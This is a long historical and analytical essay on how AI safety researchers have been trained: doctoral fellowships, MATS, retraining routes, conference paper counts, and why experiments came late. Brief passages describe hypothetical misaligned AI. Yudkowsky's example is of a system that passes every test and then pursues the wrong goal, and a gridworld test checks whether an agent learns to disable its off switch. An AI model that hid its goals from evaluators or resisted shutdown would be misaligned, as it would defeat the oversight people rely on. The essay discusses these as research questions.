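A complete record of the fellows' careers could not show what difference the fellowship made, because Open Philanthropy picked people who were likely to succeed, and most of them would have finished their doctorates without it. Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind and had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project. Liu held a Microsoft fellowship, and Lyle was studying as a Rhodes Scholar. Bergal's 2021 advertisement explicitly welcomed students who already had funding and were attracted by the mission and the community.

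The fellows' careers alone can't show how many safety researchers the fellowship added. Suppose 12 of the first 25 fellows ended up working on safety. If 10 of 25 equally strong applicants who narrowly missed the award did too, the fellowship would have added about two safety researchers, at nearly $3 million each. If only two of those applicants did, it would have added ten, at about $590,000 each.

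The funder was in a good position to make this comparison because it had hundreds of unsuccessful applicants and presumably knew which had come close. It would have needed to find out where those applicants were working a few years later. The result would still have been rough, with so few fellows, and it would have missed any influence the fellows had on their colleagues. Even if no fellow changed topic, a fellowship could have made AI's long-term effects less risky for others to raise by giving respected students a reason to talk about them.

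Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any such study. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* reported internal reviews of its grants in criminal justice and farm animal welfare, but none for AI. The review of 2019 that Gertler reposted mentioned a retreat for the AI fellows and one completed case study of Open Philanthropy's impact, without naming the study's subject. Open Philanthropy kept its case studies private because they often relied on frank conversations with grantees. That is a good reason to withhold interviews, but it could have published a table of how many fellows and narrowly rejected applicants went into safety without embarrassing anyone.

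This was not unusual in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a professional evaluator's audit of 17 other programmes, criticises funders for paying for large-scale training without knowing whether it works. The evaluator, who was new to AI safety, accepts that people who expect dangerous AI soon may not want to spend time on evaluation, but points out that a retrospective study can be cheap and need not slow a programme down.

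### The end of the programme

Open Philanthropy lists no class of fellows after 2022, and it does not appear to have said publicly why it stopped. It may have found more direct ways to pay for safety research at universities. In April 2022 it recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects using deep learning, nearly twice the expected cost of all five classes. Nearly all the recipients that Good Ventures names worked at universities, among them Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the CHAI graduate who had become a professor at MIT.

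A professor can use a grant like that to pay doctoral students, but only for work on a project the funder has already judged relevant. This would have answered Carey's criticism, but students would have lost the freedom the fellowship gave them to choose their own research. The idea that such grants replaced the fellowship is only a guess, since a funder can easily afford both. Open Philanthropy had also dropped the promise of regular gatherings from its 2022 announcement, so the community may have been winding down before the awards did.

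### The Buterin fellowship

The Future of Life Institute had meanwhile started a fellowship for students who intended to work on safety. It is named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and its first class began in 2022. The terms in the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* are close to Open Philanthropy's: five years of tuition and fees, $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and a $10,000 research fund. The institute also refunds short-listed applicants' fees for up to five doctoral applications.

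The main difference is that applicants must plan to work on AI existential safety. The institute defines this as research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or technical research that could help reduce that risk to extremely low levels. An example is giving systems objectives that do not reward them for deceiving their overseers. Preventing self-driving cars from crashing, or making AI more competent in general, qualifies only as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. Many of the first 25 Open Phil fellows would have had to argue that their work was part of such a plan.

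Among students who have already started a PhD, the institute also limits the award to those who would otherwise lack funding to work on existential safety. Open Philanthropy had invited students with funding to apply. The Buterin rule makes it more likely that the money changes what someone studies, although the institute has to rely on applicants to say what they would have done without it.

The institute lists fifteen fellows: eight from 2022, three from 2023, and two each from 2024 and 2025. Six are at Berkeley, so this fellowship has also relied heavily on a department that already had safety supervisors. Three fellows at different universities, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues had made work with deep learning. Another fellow, Zhijing Jin, is now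 an assistant professor at Toronto and can train her own students.

If fellows take a job within two years of finishing at a company racing to build general AI, the current terms also require them to donate half their gross pay, including shares and bonuses, to an agreed charity. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. It believes that joining one, even on its safety team, does more harm than good unless the company is pushing for strong, binding regulation.

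Evaluating doctoral funding therefore requires deciding what counts as success. Two of CHAI's graduates went to DeepMind, which many people would consider a good outcome for a safety-specific pipeline. The Future of Life Institute would count the same move by one of its fellows as a loss. Anyone who agrees with the institute should value its fellows' university posts much more highly than jobs at the companies, even though the companies have the most advanced systems to study.

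The Future of Life Institute says in *Fellowships* that it will not accept applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the direction of all its fellowships, and it gives no date for reopening them.

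## 2018 to 2026: training without a doctorate and the growth of safety research at universities

In June 2018, a month after announcing its first doctoral fellows, Open Philanthropy funded a much shorter kind of training. It gave MIRI $150,000 to support programmers and other technical people who were considering leaving their jobs to work on safety (date from Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*). According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected each person to need three to six months. The grant was smaller than the average cost of one doctoral fellow in the first class.

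Buck Shlegeris, who ran the project at MIRI, found the first three recipients while recruiting for the institute. The first two to finish both reproduced several published results in deep reinforcement learning. One then found a job in safety, and the other became a data scientist who hoped to move to safety later. Two people are too few to judge a programme by, but in a few months they had learned some of the practical skills that Open Philanthropy had found missing at MIRI in 2016.

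### From programmer to research engineer

The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Catherine Olsson's guide for people who wanted to retrain on their own. Olsson had left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain, and she later helped choose Open Philanthropy's 2020 fellows. She assumed that readers had a technical degree and could pass a software engineering interview at Google. She told them to expect at least 200 hours of practice, or about five full-time weeks. She advised them to pick one branch of machine learning, read a few dozen of its main papers and write their own versions of the basic algorithms. They did not need to invent anything or work on safety yet.

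Her example was Daniel Ziegler, a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning in January 2018. He asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to study, and then spent about six weeks on deep reinforcement learning with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers at roughly two hours each, which left most of the time for writing code. They tested each algorithm on very easy tasks before trying harder ones. To perform as well as OpenAI's published programs, they looked for bugs and compared small details, such as how the programs processed what the agent observed. OpenAI's safety team then hired Ziegler as an engineer.

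80,000 Hours contrasted Ziegler's six weeks of study with a PhD that might have taken six years. The comparison is fair for the job he wanted, since he was joining experienced researchers who could decide which experiments were worth running, but it would be misleading for someone who wanted to make those decisions. Ziegler wished he had spent a little longer on the concepts and mathematics. Olsson's list of employers included CHAI, which was looking for research engineers to test its ideas on deep learning systems.

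OpenAI also trained beginners itself. Its Fellows program offered up to six people paid six-month apprenticeships, each with a company researcher as mentor (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018, *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018*). Fellows spent two months on a curriculum and a research proposal, then four months carrying out the proposal. According to Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, all six members of the first class wrote or contributed to papers, and the company hired "a number" of them. OpenAI (2019) announced that it had hired all six members of the second class, whose backgrounds included classical music and statistics.

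OpenAI gave priority to applicants who could stay on, so the hiring rate partly reflects whom it chose. The apprenticeship resembled a very short doctorate. Like an ordinary machine learning PhD, it mainly trained people for general AI research, and the subjects OpenAI advertised were multi-agent learning, generative models and robotics. Fellows could still have worked with safety researchers, since John Schulman, who helped write the call for applications, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*.

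### MATS

MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley and London, has trained hundreds of people for AI safety work. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. In summer 2023 it had 60 scholars and 15 mentors (Rocket, Gil et al., 2023). By summer 2026, about 2,200 people were applying for about 120 places with about 100 mentors, according to an analysis of selection at MATS. A language model screened out weak applications, and about 600 applicants reached the stage where mentors ranked the candidates they wanted, much as professors in many computing departments choose their doctoral students.

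MATS says each fellow in its winter 2027 class will receive $6,400 a month, housing and, on the technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellows had $10,000 a year for all their research expenses, so the computing allowance alone could be about nineteen times as large at an annual rate.

The autumn 2026 class at MATS lasts ten weeks and the winter class lasts twelve. Both are shorter than the six months that Gleave says a single experiment can easily take. Fellows can apply to stay for another six to twelve months, and more than 80 per cent of applicants succeed. The longest stay is therefore about fifteen months, less than a fifth of the length of the median computing doctorate.

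MATS counts 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, and reports that 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. In an earlier announcement, it gave 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025. The share may be lower now because some of the 2025 alumni were still looking for jobs. These figures don't show how many alumni would have gone into safety without MATS. MATS could estimate this roughly by tracking the hundreds of applicants who reached the final stage of selection but missed a place, as Open Philanthropy could have done with its fellowship.

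In a 2025 survey, 123 alumni chose to say what they thought they had gained. Of these, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded in its commentary on the survey that alumni named connections and credentials more often than skills. But skills were the most common single answer, so the conclusion holds only if one adds the other three answers together, and the same person may have given all three. The respondents were also probably more successful and committed than the alumni who didn't answer.

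| Route | Length | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI retraining grants | Three to six months | Income, guidance, practice in reproducing results | Original research, experience of peer review |
| Olsson's guide | At least 200 hours | A plan for practising alone | Income, a regular mentor, original research |
| OpenAI Fellows | Six months | Income, a mentor, an original project | A requirement to work on safety |
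| MATS | Ten to twelve weeks, often extended | Income, a safety mentor, an original project | Time for several long projects |

None of these routes leads to a degree, so people who take one and never do a doctorate will find it hard to become professors and train their own students. MATS can run without many professors because it finds mentors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

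MATS is also useful to PhD students and people with doctorates. Although it accepts people without machine learning experience, 10 per cent of its scholars in 2023 were doing a PhD and another 13 per cent already had one. A student could learn to run experiments in an ordinary department and then get advice from a MATS mentor on which experiments mattered for safety. Gleave thought an ordinary doctorate usually lacked such advice.

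### From nine conference papers to 999

Safety has also become a much more common subject at machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports a count of safety papers among the 55,794 that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019.

| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
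| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The final total for 2026 should be higher, because NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. The count starts in 2019, after the first experimental safety papers, so it doesn't measure how fast the subject grew in the first years of experimental work.

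DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four groups: the safety of advanced systems, including systems that pursue the wrong goals; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The boundaries are fuzzy, and small errors matter most in the early years. If the model wrongly labelled three in a thousand other papers as safety, it would add about eight papers in 2019, nearly as many as it found. In 2026 the same error rate would add 33 to a total of 999. The 25-fold rise in safety's share is therefore uncertain, but errors on this scale could not have produced most of the growth.

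The field's vocabulary may also have changed. The model was given only titles and abstracts, and someone who did relevant work in 2019 might not have described it as safety in the abstract.

The researchers who made the count also searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full texts were available. The number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10 per cent of the links, but including these would raise the linked share in 2026 only from about 16 to 17 per cent.

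The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so most of the 804 papers probably came from universities, though other companies also publish at these conferences. The authors may have learned about the subject from someone they did not thank, so a missing link does not prove that they found it on their own. Still, safety research no longer depends on the small group of people who wrote and funded the first experimental papers. Funding within that group remains concentrated. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers since 2019, and the next most frequent philanthropic funder appears in 10.

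Nearly three-quarters of the 2,328 safety papers are about four subjects. There are 657 on interpretability, 457 on training systems to behave as intended, 298 on resistance to attack, and 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave. Another 27 are on agent foundations, MIRI's old speciality. Only nine are on control, which means preventing harm from a system even if its goals are bad, though control researchers may publish mostly elsewhere.

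Commenters on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicted much of this in 2023. One expected universities to favor research on robustness and interpretability over alignment. Another thought most new money would go to making current systems follow their trainers' intentions, to ethics, and to traditional hazard analysis. He could not see how a student would publish enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with everyone's interests. If he was right, a department may now train many safety researchers but few who work on the problems that worried MIRI.

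### A much larger count

The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific research worldwide, estimates in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, far more than the 114 in the conference count for 2019 to 2022.

The difference is partly due to what counts as safety. ETO wrote its own definition because there was no authoritative journal or agreed boundary, and it included subjects such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. A paper on gender bias in software that ranks job applicants could count as safety research under ETO's definition, but the conference classifier would probably put it under ethics and fairness.

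ETO also searched a far larger body of literature, but comparing percentages removes most of the effect of that difference. Safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research by ETO's estimate and 0.7 per cent of conference papers from 2019 to 2022. The wider definition therefore seems to roughly triple the count, and the larger database seems to account for the remaining factor of about ninety. This split is approximate because the years do not match exactly and selective conferences may favour different subjects from other publications.

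The definition of safety research has a bigger effect on the trend. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update with about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, reports growth of 312 per cent over that period. AI research as a whole also grew quickly, so safety remained at about 2 per cent of it. In the conference count, safety's share more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2023. Both results can be right if research on fairness and reliability kept pace with AI research as a whole while research on the dangers of advanced systems grew faster. ETO used a trained model to find the articles and warns that it sometimes includes irrelevant ones, so its numbers are estimates too.

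ETO's data give more direct evidence about universities, since the three largest producers of safety articles in the update are Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Google. But like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, ETO counts work unrelated to extinction.

### Starting a PhD in 2026

In the 2022 discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter thought universities might solve alignment in 100 years, "but we need it in 10", which would be about 2032. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2026 will finish at about that time, in 2031 if it takes five years or 2033 if it takes the median seven.

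The delay matters less if students do useful research along the way. Suppose someone who goes straight into safety research produces two units of useful work a year. A doctoral student produces one a year for five years, because of courses, teaching and the adviser's other priorities, and four a year after graduating. After *t* years, for *t* of at least five, their totals are:

- Without a doctorate: 2*t*
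- With a doctorate: 5 + 4(*t* − 5)

The two totals are equal after seven and a half years, so a student who started this autumn would catch up in spring 2034. But if the student also produced two units a year during the doctorate, they would never fall behind and would pull ahead from 2031.

People who disagree about doctorates may therefore be disagreeing about what students do before they graduate. Gleave sees freedom in having a hands-off adviser, which supports the optimistic case. A commenter on the 2022 essay was closer to the pessimistic case, expecting graduate students to get better mentoring on average than people at nonprofits or working alone, but to spend most of their time on irrelevant problems. How much students contribute before graduating probably depends on the supervisor, and a student who joins a professor already working on safety can start contributing long before 2031.

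*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, written by an Amsterdam doctoral student in 2023, points out that growing academic interest has two opposite effects on the value of a doctorate. It makes the degree more useful because graduates are more likely to find university jobs in alignment, but less useful because other academics will do more of the same research anyway. The second effect matters more for a student planning to work on interpretability than for one with a neglected problem and a supervisor willing to guide it.

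In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency lasting six to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year. One track offers a two-year staff position for people who want it "rather than a PhD or postdoc". Someone who starts in early 2027 could finish in early 2029, two years before a doctoral student who began a few months earlier. But the residency is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, so it can replace a doctorate only for people who have already learned to do research. Another track is for people who want to redirect existing expertise towards safety, including recent PhDs and machine learning professors, and it adds a period of safety work to the training they received elsewhere.

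Students who do want a doctorate have at least one fewer source of funding to apply to this year, because the Future of Life Institute has paused its fellowships.

### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Many safety researchers still exchange ideas outside academic publications. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, describes four ways that people worried about existential risk from AI develop and spread their ideas: online communities, including career advice and forums; forecasting; research papers; and prize competitions. Only research papers are a standard academic channel, and many in this field appear without peer review.

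The study covers one community and does not examine others closely, such as researchers concerned with the present harms of AI. It therefore can't show how much safety research happens outside academic channels, and many of the people who wrote the 804 unlinked conference papers may not belong to this community. People can also take university posts and remain in the community. An abstract for a talk by Ahmed at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, describes the community's members as spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

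*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to argue that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a close group with shared jargon may come to think alike. The paper proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, document their claims and disclose red-teaming results. Outsiders could then check a claim without knowing or trusting the person who made it. This would provide some of the scrutiny of journals and conferences without their delays, but only if qualified outsiders took the time to check.

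*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports on a group of 36 newcomers, 75 per cent of whom published their results in some form. About 43 per cent of the group had work accepted at a conference, and another 32 per cent published only in other ways, such as a paper without a conference acceptance, a post on LessWrong or a collection of code. Within five months of finishing at MATS, 61 per cent of the group were working on safety full-time, so evidently many had found work or funding without a conference paper.

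## Whether the missing pipeline explains the late turn to experiments

Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, but the first safety papers to report experiments on deep learning systems appeared in the summer of 2017. The missing PhD pipeline might explain much of this gap of nearly five years. The best case for that view goes like this:

1. Almost no machine learning professor would supervise a thesis on the risks of advanced AI, so almost no student wrote one.
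2. Without those students, the field had few people who could train a learning system and measure what it did.
3. People who cannot run experiments do theory, so safety research was theoretical by default.

If all this is right, opening a centre like CHAI in 2012 would have brought the experiments forward by years. But doctorates take a long time, which limits how much difference even an early centre could have made.

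### The training lag

CHAI opened in August 2016, after Berkeley had chosen that autumn's students, so the first students it could have attracted started in 2017. If a doctorate takes five or six years, they finished in 2022 or 2023. The turn to experiments was well under way by then, so CHAI's own graduates cannot have started it.

Someone who finished a doctorate by 2016 must have started in about 2010 or 2011. CHAI's launch grant came a year before its first full intake, so a funder who wanted graduates by 2016 would have had to act in 2009 or 2010, about five years before Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk.

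That funder would also have had to guess which methods to teach. David Krueger recalls in *Diary of a doomer* that he heard a five-minute talk on deep learning at a medical college in Houston in the summer of 2009, which the professor ended with the conventional wisdom that neural networks "don't work". A student who began a safety doctorate in 2010 would probably have learned methods other than deep learning.

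Students do not wait for their degrees to publish, however. Paul Christiano finished his PhD in 2017, according to Filan (2021), so he was still a student when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016. Tom Everitt was still a student in Canberra when he worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Adam Gleave was in his fifth year in 2022 and had published his experiments on adversarial policies two years earlier. If a student needs two or three years to produce a first substantial experiment, the dates look like this:

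| Start of doctorate | First substantial experiment | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2012 or 2013 | 2015 or 2016 |
| 2013 | 2015 or 2016 | 2018 or 2019 |
| 2017 | 2019 or 2020 | 2022 or 2023 |

Someone who saw the 2012 breakthrough and started a doctorate the next autumn could therefore have published a safety experiment by the autumn of 2015 or 2016, between about nine months and just under two years before the first such papers appeared. Even if new students had started at the ideal time, most of the five-year gap would have remained.

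Students who had already started their PhDs could have moved faster. Rohin Shah switched from programming languages to safety partway through his PhD once there were professors nearby who cared about it, and a machine learning student could have done the same in 2013. Jacob Steinhardt was well placed to do so because he knew machine learning and had already argued with MIRI's staff about safety. He needed someone to tell him that a safety experiment was a good use of his time, and an interested supervisor might have done that.

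Some experiments didn't need deep learning. The grids in the *Gridworlds* paper have at most 100 squares. If a world also contains a button that is either pressed or unpressed, the agent can be in at most 200 situations. With four possible moves in each, all its estimates fit in a table of 800 numbers. Students were training agents with tables like this long before 2012, and any of them could have checked in an afternoon, on an ordinary computer, whether an agent learns to disable its off switch. The result would have been predictable, but so were many of the results in 2017. For these simple demonstrations, the gap is fifteen or twenty years rather than five, and neither the technology nor the length of a doctorate explains it.

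### Whether there were students to supervise

Krueger believes he was the second person to go into AI largely because of the risk of human extinction. His account of his master's degree at Montreal, which he began in 2013, suggests why others might have hesitated. When a colleague asked over drinks what would happen after AI became superhuman, he answered that it would "eat the earth", and the whole table looked at him as if he were crazy. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, thought such worries came from reading too much science fiction. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the research group argued about the subject in an email thread with 66 replies, 21 by Krueger and 11 by Bengio.

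Krueger's count is probably too low. He says he kept a low profile at first because he did not know how people would react, and he would not have noticed anyone else doing the same. But even ten such students, rather than two, would be very few for a worldwide field. More supervisors might have encouraged more students to come forward, but some of the extra places would probably have gone to people with no particular interest in the risks.

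He also got the training he wanted, in Montreal, which he considered the best place in the world for deep learning at the time. His case supports the claim that a safety-specific pipeline was missing, but it is evidence against the idea that students worried about AI could not get into machine learning.

Stuart Russell was the obvious person to guide such students, and he began speaking publicly about the risks in 2013. But Krueger recalls in the second part of *Diary of a doomer* that deep learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI", meaning methods older than machine learning). The label was unfair, since Russell had helped invent inverse reinforcement learning, but it suggests that if he had opened a centre in 2013, students who wanted to do deep learning might have gone elsewhere.

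### Whether anyone could run the experiments

MIRI clearly lacked the skills to run experiments. During the October 2013 conversation that MIRI later published, Steinhardt said it would be stupid to compare how well Yudkowsky and a random machine learning researcher could implement an algorithm, because Yudkowsky had spent no time developing that skill. Nobody in the room disputed this description. Steinhardt was defending academics, whose first ideas about safety he thought Yudkowsky was judging just as unfairly.

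An organisation can acquire a skill without putting anyone through a five-year doctorate. By 2018 a strong programmer like Daniel Ziegler could learn enough deep reinforcement learning in six weeks to get a job on OpenAI's safety team. This would have been harder in 2013, before researchers had published so much reliable code, but even six months of study would have been much quicker than a doctorate.

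OpenAI also hired people with doctorates in other subjects, including Christiano, whose doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from a given amount of data and computation. Bergal (2019) describes him as a graduate of Berkeley's theory group. At OpenAI he was the lead author of the paper on learning from human preferences and, according to Filan, eventually ran the team for aligning language models. The author table did not classify Christiano's training. He belongs with Steinhardt in the general machine learning pipeline, so that pipeline accounts for two of the nineteen.

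Christiano's case is good evidence that a mathematician could move into experiments quickly with the right colleagues. MIRI had worked with him since 2012, so it knew at least one person capable of the change, but unlike OpenAI it could not offer him experienced engineers and plenty of computing power. A small institute that wanted to run experiments in 2014 would have had to hire two or three such people together, since a lone theorist would have had nobody to learn from.

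### What groups did when they had the choice

If safety researchers did theory only because they could not do experiments, groups with doctoral students in computing should have been the ones to experiment early. The main cases do not fit this pattern well.

| Group | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter's group in Canberra | Its doctoral students mostly proved theorems about ideal agents. | A safety-specific pipeline was not enough to produce experiments. |
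| CHAI | Its students began mostly with theory and moved into experiments within a few years. | A safety-specific pipeline can produce experiments once supervisors want them. |
| FHI | It had no doctoral scholarships when it helped fund the experiments in *Trial without Error*. | Experiments did not require a safety-specific pipeline. |
| OpenAI | It hired Christiano, whose doctorate was on another subject. | The general machine learning pipeline was useful, so poor access to it could have caused delay. |

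Four groups are a small sample, and the two with doctoral students had founders who liked proofs. A proper test of the claim would need a deep learning professor who, in 2013, feared human extinction and had several students, but there does not seem to have been one. Bengio, who now campaigns on these risks, had students then but was not yet worried about extinction. If he had changed his mind ten years earlier, his laboratory might well have started with experiments, and nothing in the table rules that out.

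### Reasons people gave at the time

MIRI's staff did not describe theory as a fallback. In October 2013, Yudkowsky argued that tests on existing systems would reveal little about a superintelligent one. He accepted that after a thousand draws from a barrel without a failure, the next draw from the same barrel had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. But he thought a system that becomes far more intelligent, or rewrites itself, is in effect drawing from a different barrel.

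Yudkowsky's example was an AI that can make people happy only by making them smile. It behaves well 10,000 times and passes every test. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, and covers everything with them. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that an AI with such a crude picture of the world would break down long before it became dangerous, since the world keeps changing and any useful system has to cope with that. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had been wrong about which one it was pursuing.

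Yudkowsky's answer is convincing, because a system can know a great deal and still have the wrong goal, but it is a poor reason to avoid experiments. If the danger comes from a change of circumstances, an experimenter can change the circumstances and see what happens. Leike and colleagues did this four years later when they moved a bridge by one square and watched trained agents run into lava. That was a far smaller change than the arrival of superintelligence, so Yudkowsky could fairly have said that the result settled little. But someone used to running experiments would probably have thought of such a test, and this is the best reason to think that the missing skills affected which ideas MIRI pursued as well as which ones it could carry out.

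Muehlhauser had a different reason. In 2013, he thought the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms. But he compared a safe system to autopilot software, where engineers choose a different design from the start in order to get guarantees. On that view, safety researchers were trying to avoid the kluge, so there was little point in studying it closely. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it in a system's development. If he was right, ordinary machine learning systems were worth studying even if nobody had designed them to be safe.

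Not all the visitors wanted to start experiments right away, either. Anyone who agreed with Karnofsky that the hardest questions should be left until AI had improved would have waited whether or not they had students.

In June 2015, just after becoming MIRI's director, Soares took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone asked how MIRI could know, without concrete feedback, that its work would matter to future AI developers. He replied by imagining a visit to Andrey Kolmogorov while he was working out the foundations of probability theory. If asked about the chance that his theory would be useful, Kolmogorov might have said he was still trying to define "chance". Soares thought AI was at a similar stage. Even with unlimited computing power, Soares would not have known how to write a program that reliably made as much diamond as possible.

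The comparison helps explain why MIRI did not see its lack of experimenters as a problem. If the obstacle is that nobody can define the goal, a student who knows how to train neural networks is not much help. But people had gambled and sold insurance for centuries before Kolmogorov, and mathematicians knew from that experience what a theory of probability needed to explain. MIRI had much less experience to draw on. Experiments could have supplied some of it, even if Soares was right that the theory was the important part.

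Some people at MIRI also feared that good research would speed up AI. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that news of academic growth left him with mixed feelings. Muehlhauser was concerned about secrecy because he worried that somebody might use knowledge about safe AI to build an unsafe one. These fears would have made it awkward to have doctoral students, who need to publish. But the fear applied to theory too. Soares accepted in 2015 that a good theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty would probably make advanced AI arrive sooner. He said he would rather have ten years with solid foundations than twenty years in which people spent nineteen on hacks and one on patches. Since he was willing to have AI arrive sooner for the sake of better theory, fear of speeding up AI cannot by itself explain why MIRI preferred theory to experiments.

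Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares gave a lack of machine learning staff as the reason for doing mathematics. This counts somewhat against the pipeline explanation, though people rarely notice the projects they would have thought of with different training.

### What people said later

The later accounts put more weight on how other researchers behaved. Krueger, writing more than a decade after he arrived in Montreal, remembers that at first virtually everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him or called him a fearmonger. He dates the change to about 2016, when *Concrete Problems* came out and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. After that, people treated him as respectfully as any colleague, but they still weren't interested. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe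 their work on computer vision.

Krueger reproduces an email he sent to the Montreal group during the argument over *Superintelligence*, in which he told his colleagues that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He was trying to win them over and may have exaggerated, but the email suggests that the years before 2016 were less bleak than they look in his later account, or at least that he felt more hopeful then.

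Krueger's dates fit the idea that hostility held back experiments, since the first experimental papers came within about a year of the hostility easing. But experimental work could also have reduced the hostility. Krueger credits *Concrete Problems*, which was about problems ready for experiments, with making the subject more legitimate. In that case, earlier experiments might have eased the hostility sooner, and a handful of students in 2013 could have mattered more than their number suggests.

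Christiano offered a milder view of the mainstream in 2019. Bergal lists Christiano's disagreements with MIRI, including his belief that there was not yet good evidence for confident pessimism, so people who were not worried then might become worried as AI approached human level. He was explaining his optimism, not why experiments came late, but his point applies even more strongly to 2013, when there was less evidence. A machine learning student then could have heard all of MIRI's arguments, found them interesting, and reasonably chosen another topic.

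Later events fit his prediction fairly well. Krueger thinks large language models are why AI researchers finally accepted that the problems were real. According to Transformer, Naomi Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says that academia is "not hurting for students". Universities also added supervisors and fellowships in the meantime, so better evidence was not the only change, but a few dozen fellowships can't explain why the subject became fashionable across a whole discipline.

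### Whether theory caused the shortage

The focus on theory could easily have caused the lack of students, rather than resulting from it as in the three-step argument. People who think their open problems are theorems to prove look for mathematicians, and the mathematicians they hire are likely to agree.

In 2013, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed that the work needed more people. Karnofsky said they could either interest mathematicians or go after academics in Steinhardt's field, and MIRI was mostly trying to interest mathematicians. Yudkowsky said that much of his strategy came from the experience of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted molecular nanotechnology. He said, "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work." Muehlhauser's later case study of nanotechnology suggests a different lesson, that its supporters had themselves alienated scientists in neighbouring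 fields. If Yudkowsky misread that history, he gave up too early on the academics who could have supervised students.

MIRI's own measures of success support the same conclusion. Asked about them in 2015, Soares listed papers, conferences attended, forum posts, research associates, people who had been to a workshop, technical results by outsiders and the size of the research team, among other things. The list included no doctoral students or theses. He also said that MIRI lacked talented people more than it lacked money at the time. It had three researchers and planned to find more through four or five workshops and a summer fellowship. Its reading guide taught these recruits logic, and MIRI had made little effort to attract machine learning students.

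The order of events mostly suggests that MIRI turned to experiments late because of its strategy rather than a shortage of trained students. Muehlhauser called experiments a diversion in 2011, before deep learning became dominant and before MIRI had reason to want students who knew it. In 2017 the institute changed its strategy first and then advertised for engineers with machine learning experience. Jessica Taylor is a partial exception, because she was due to join in August 2015 and MIRI announced its machine learning agenda the following May. A recruit with the right background may therefore have changed what the institute worked on, though only from one kind of theory to another.

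Reverse causation is less convincing for FHI. Oxford's appointment rules would have made it very hard to hire a machine learning supervisor, regardless of what Bostrom and his colleagues thought about experiments. It also does not explain Krueger's experience, because MIRI's agenda did not influence what Bengio's students found ridiculous.

### Several causes with the same result

Other causes could also have left the field short of students, and would have discouraged experiments even if the students had been there:

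- **Theoretical framing:** if the published problems are about logic, machine learning students see nothing they know how to work on.
- **Doubts about deep learning:** someone who expects general AI to come from other methods has no reason to support years of training in this one.
- **Fear of speeding up AI:** a group that wants to keep some results private cannot offer students much to publish.
- **Scarce computing power:** students avoid topics that need machines their department cannot afford, though this was a smaller problem before 2016 than it is now.
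- **Hostility from mainstream researchers:** students who expect ridicule choose another subject or keep their interest to themselves.

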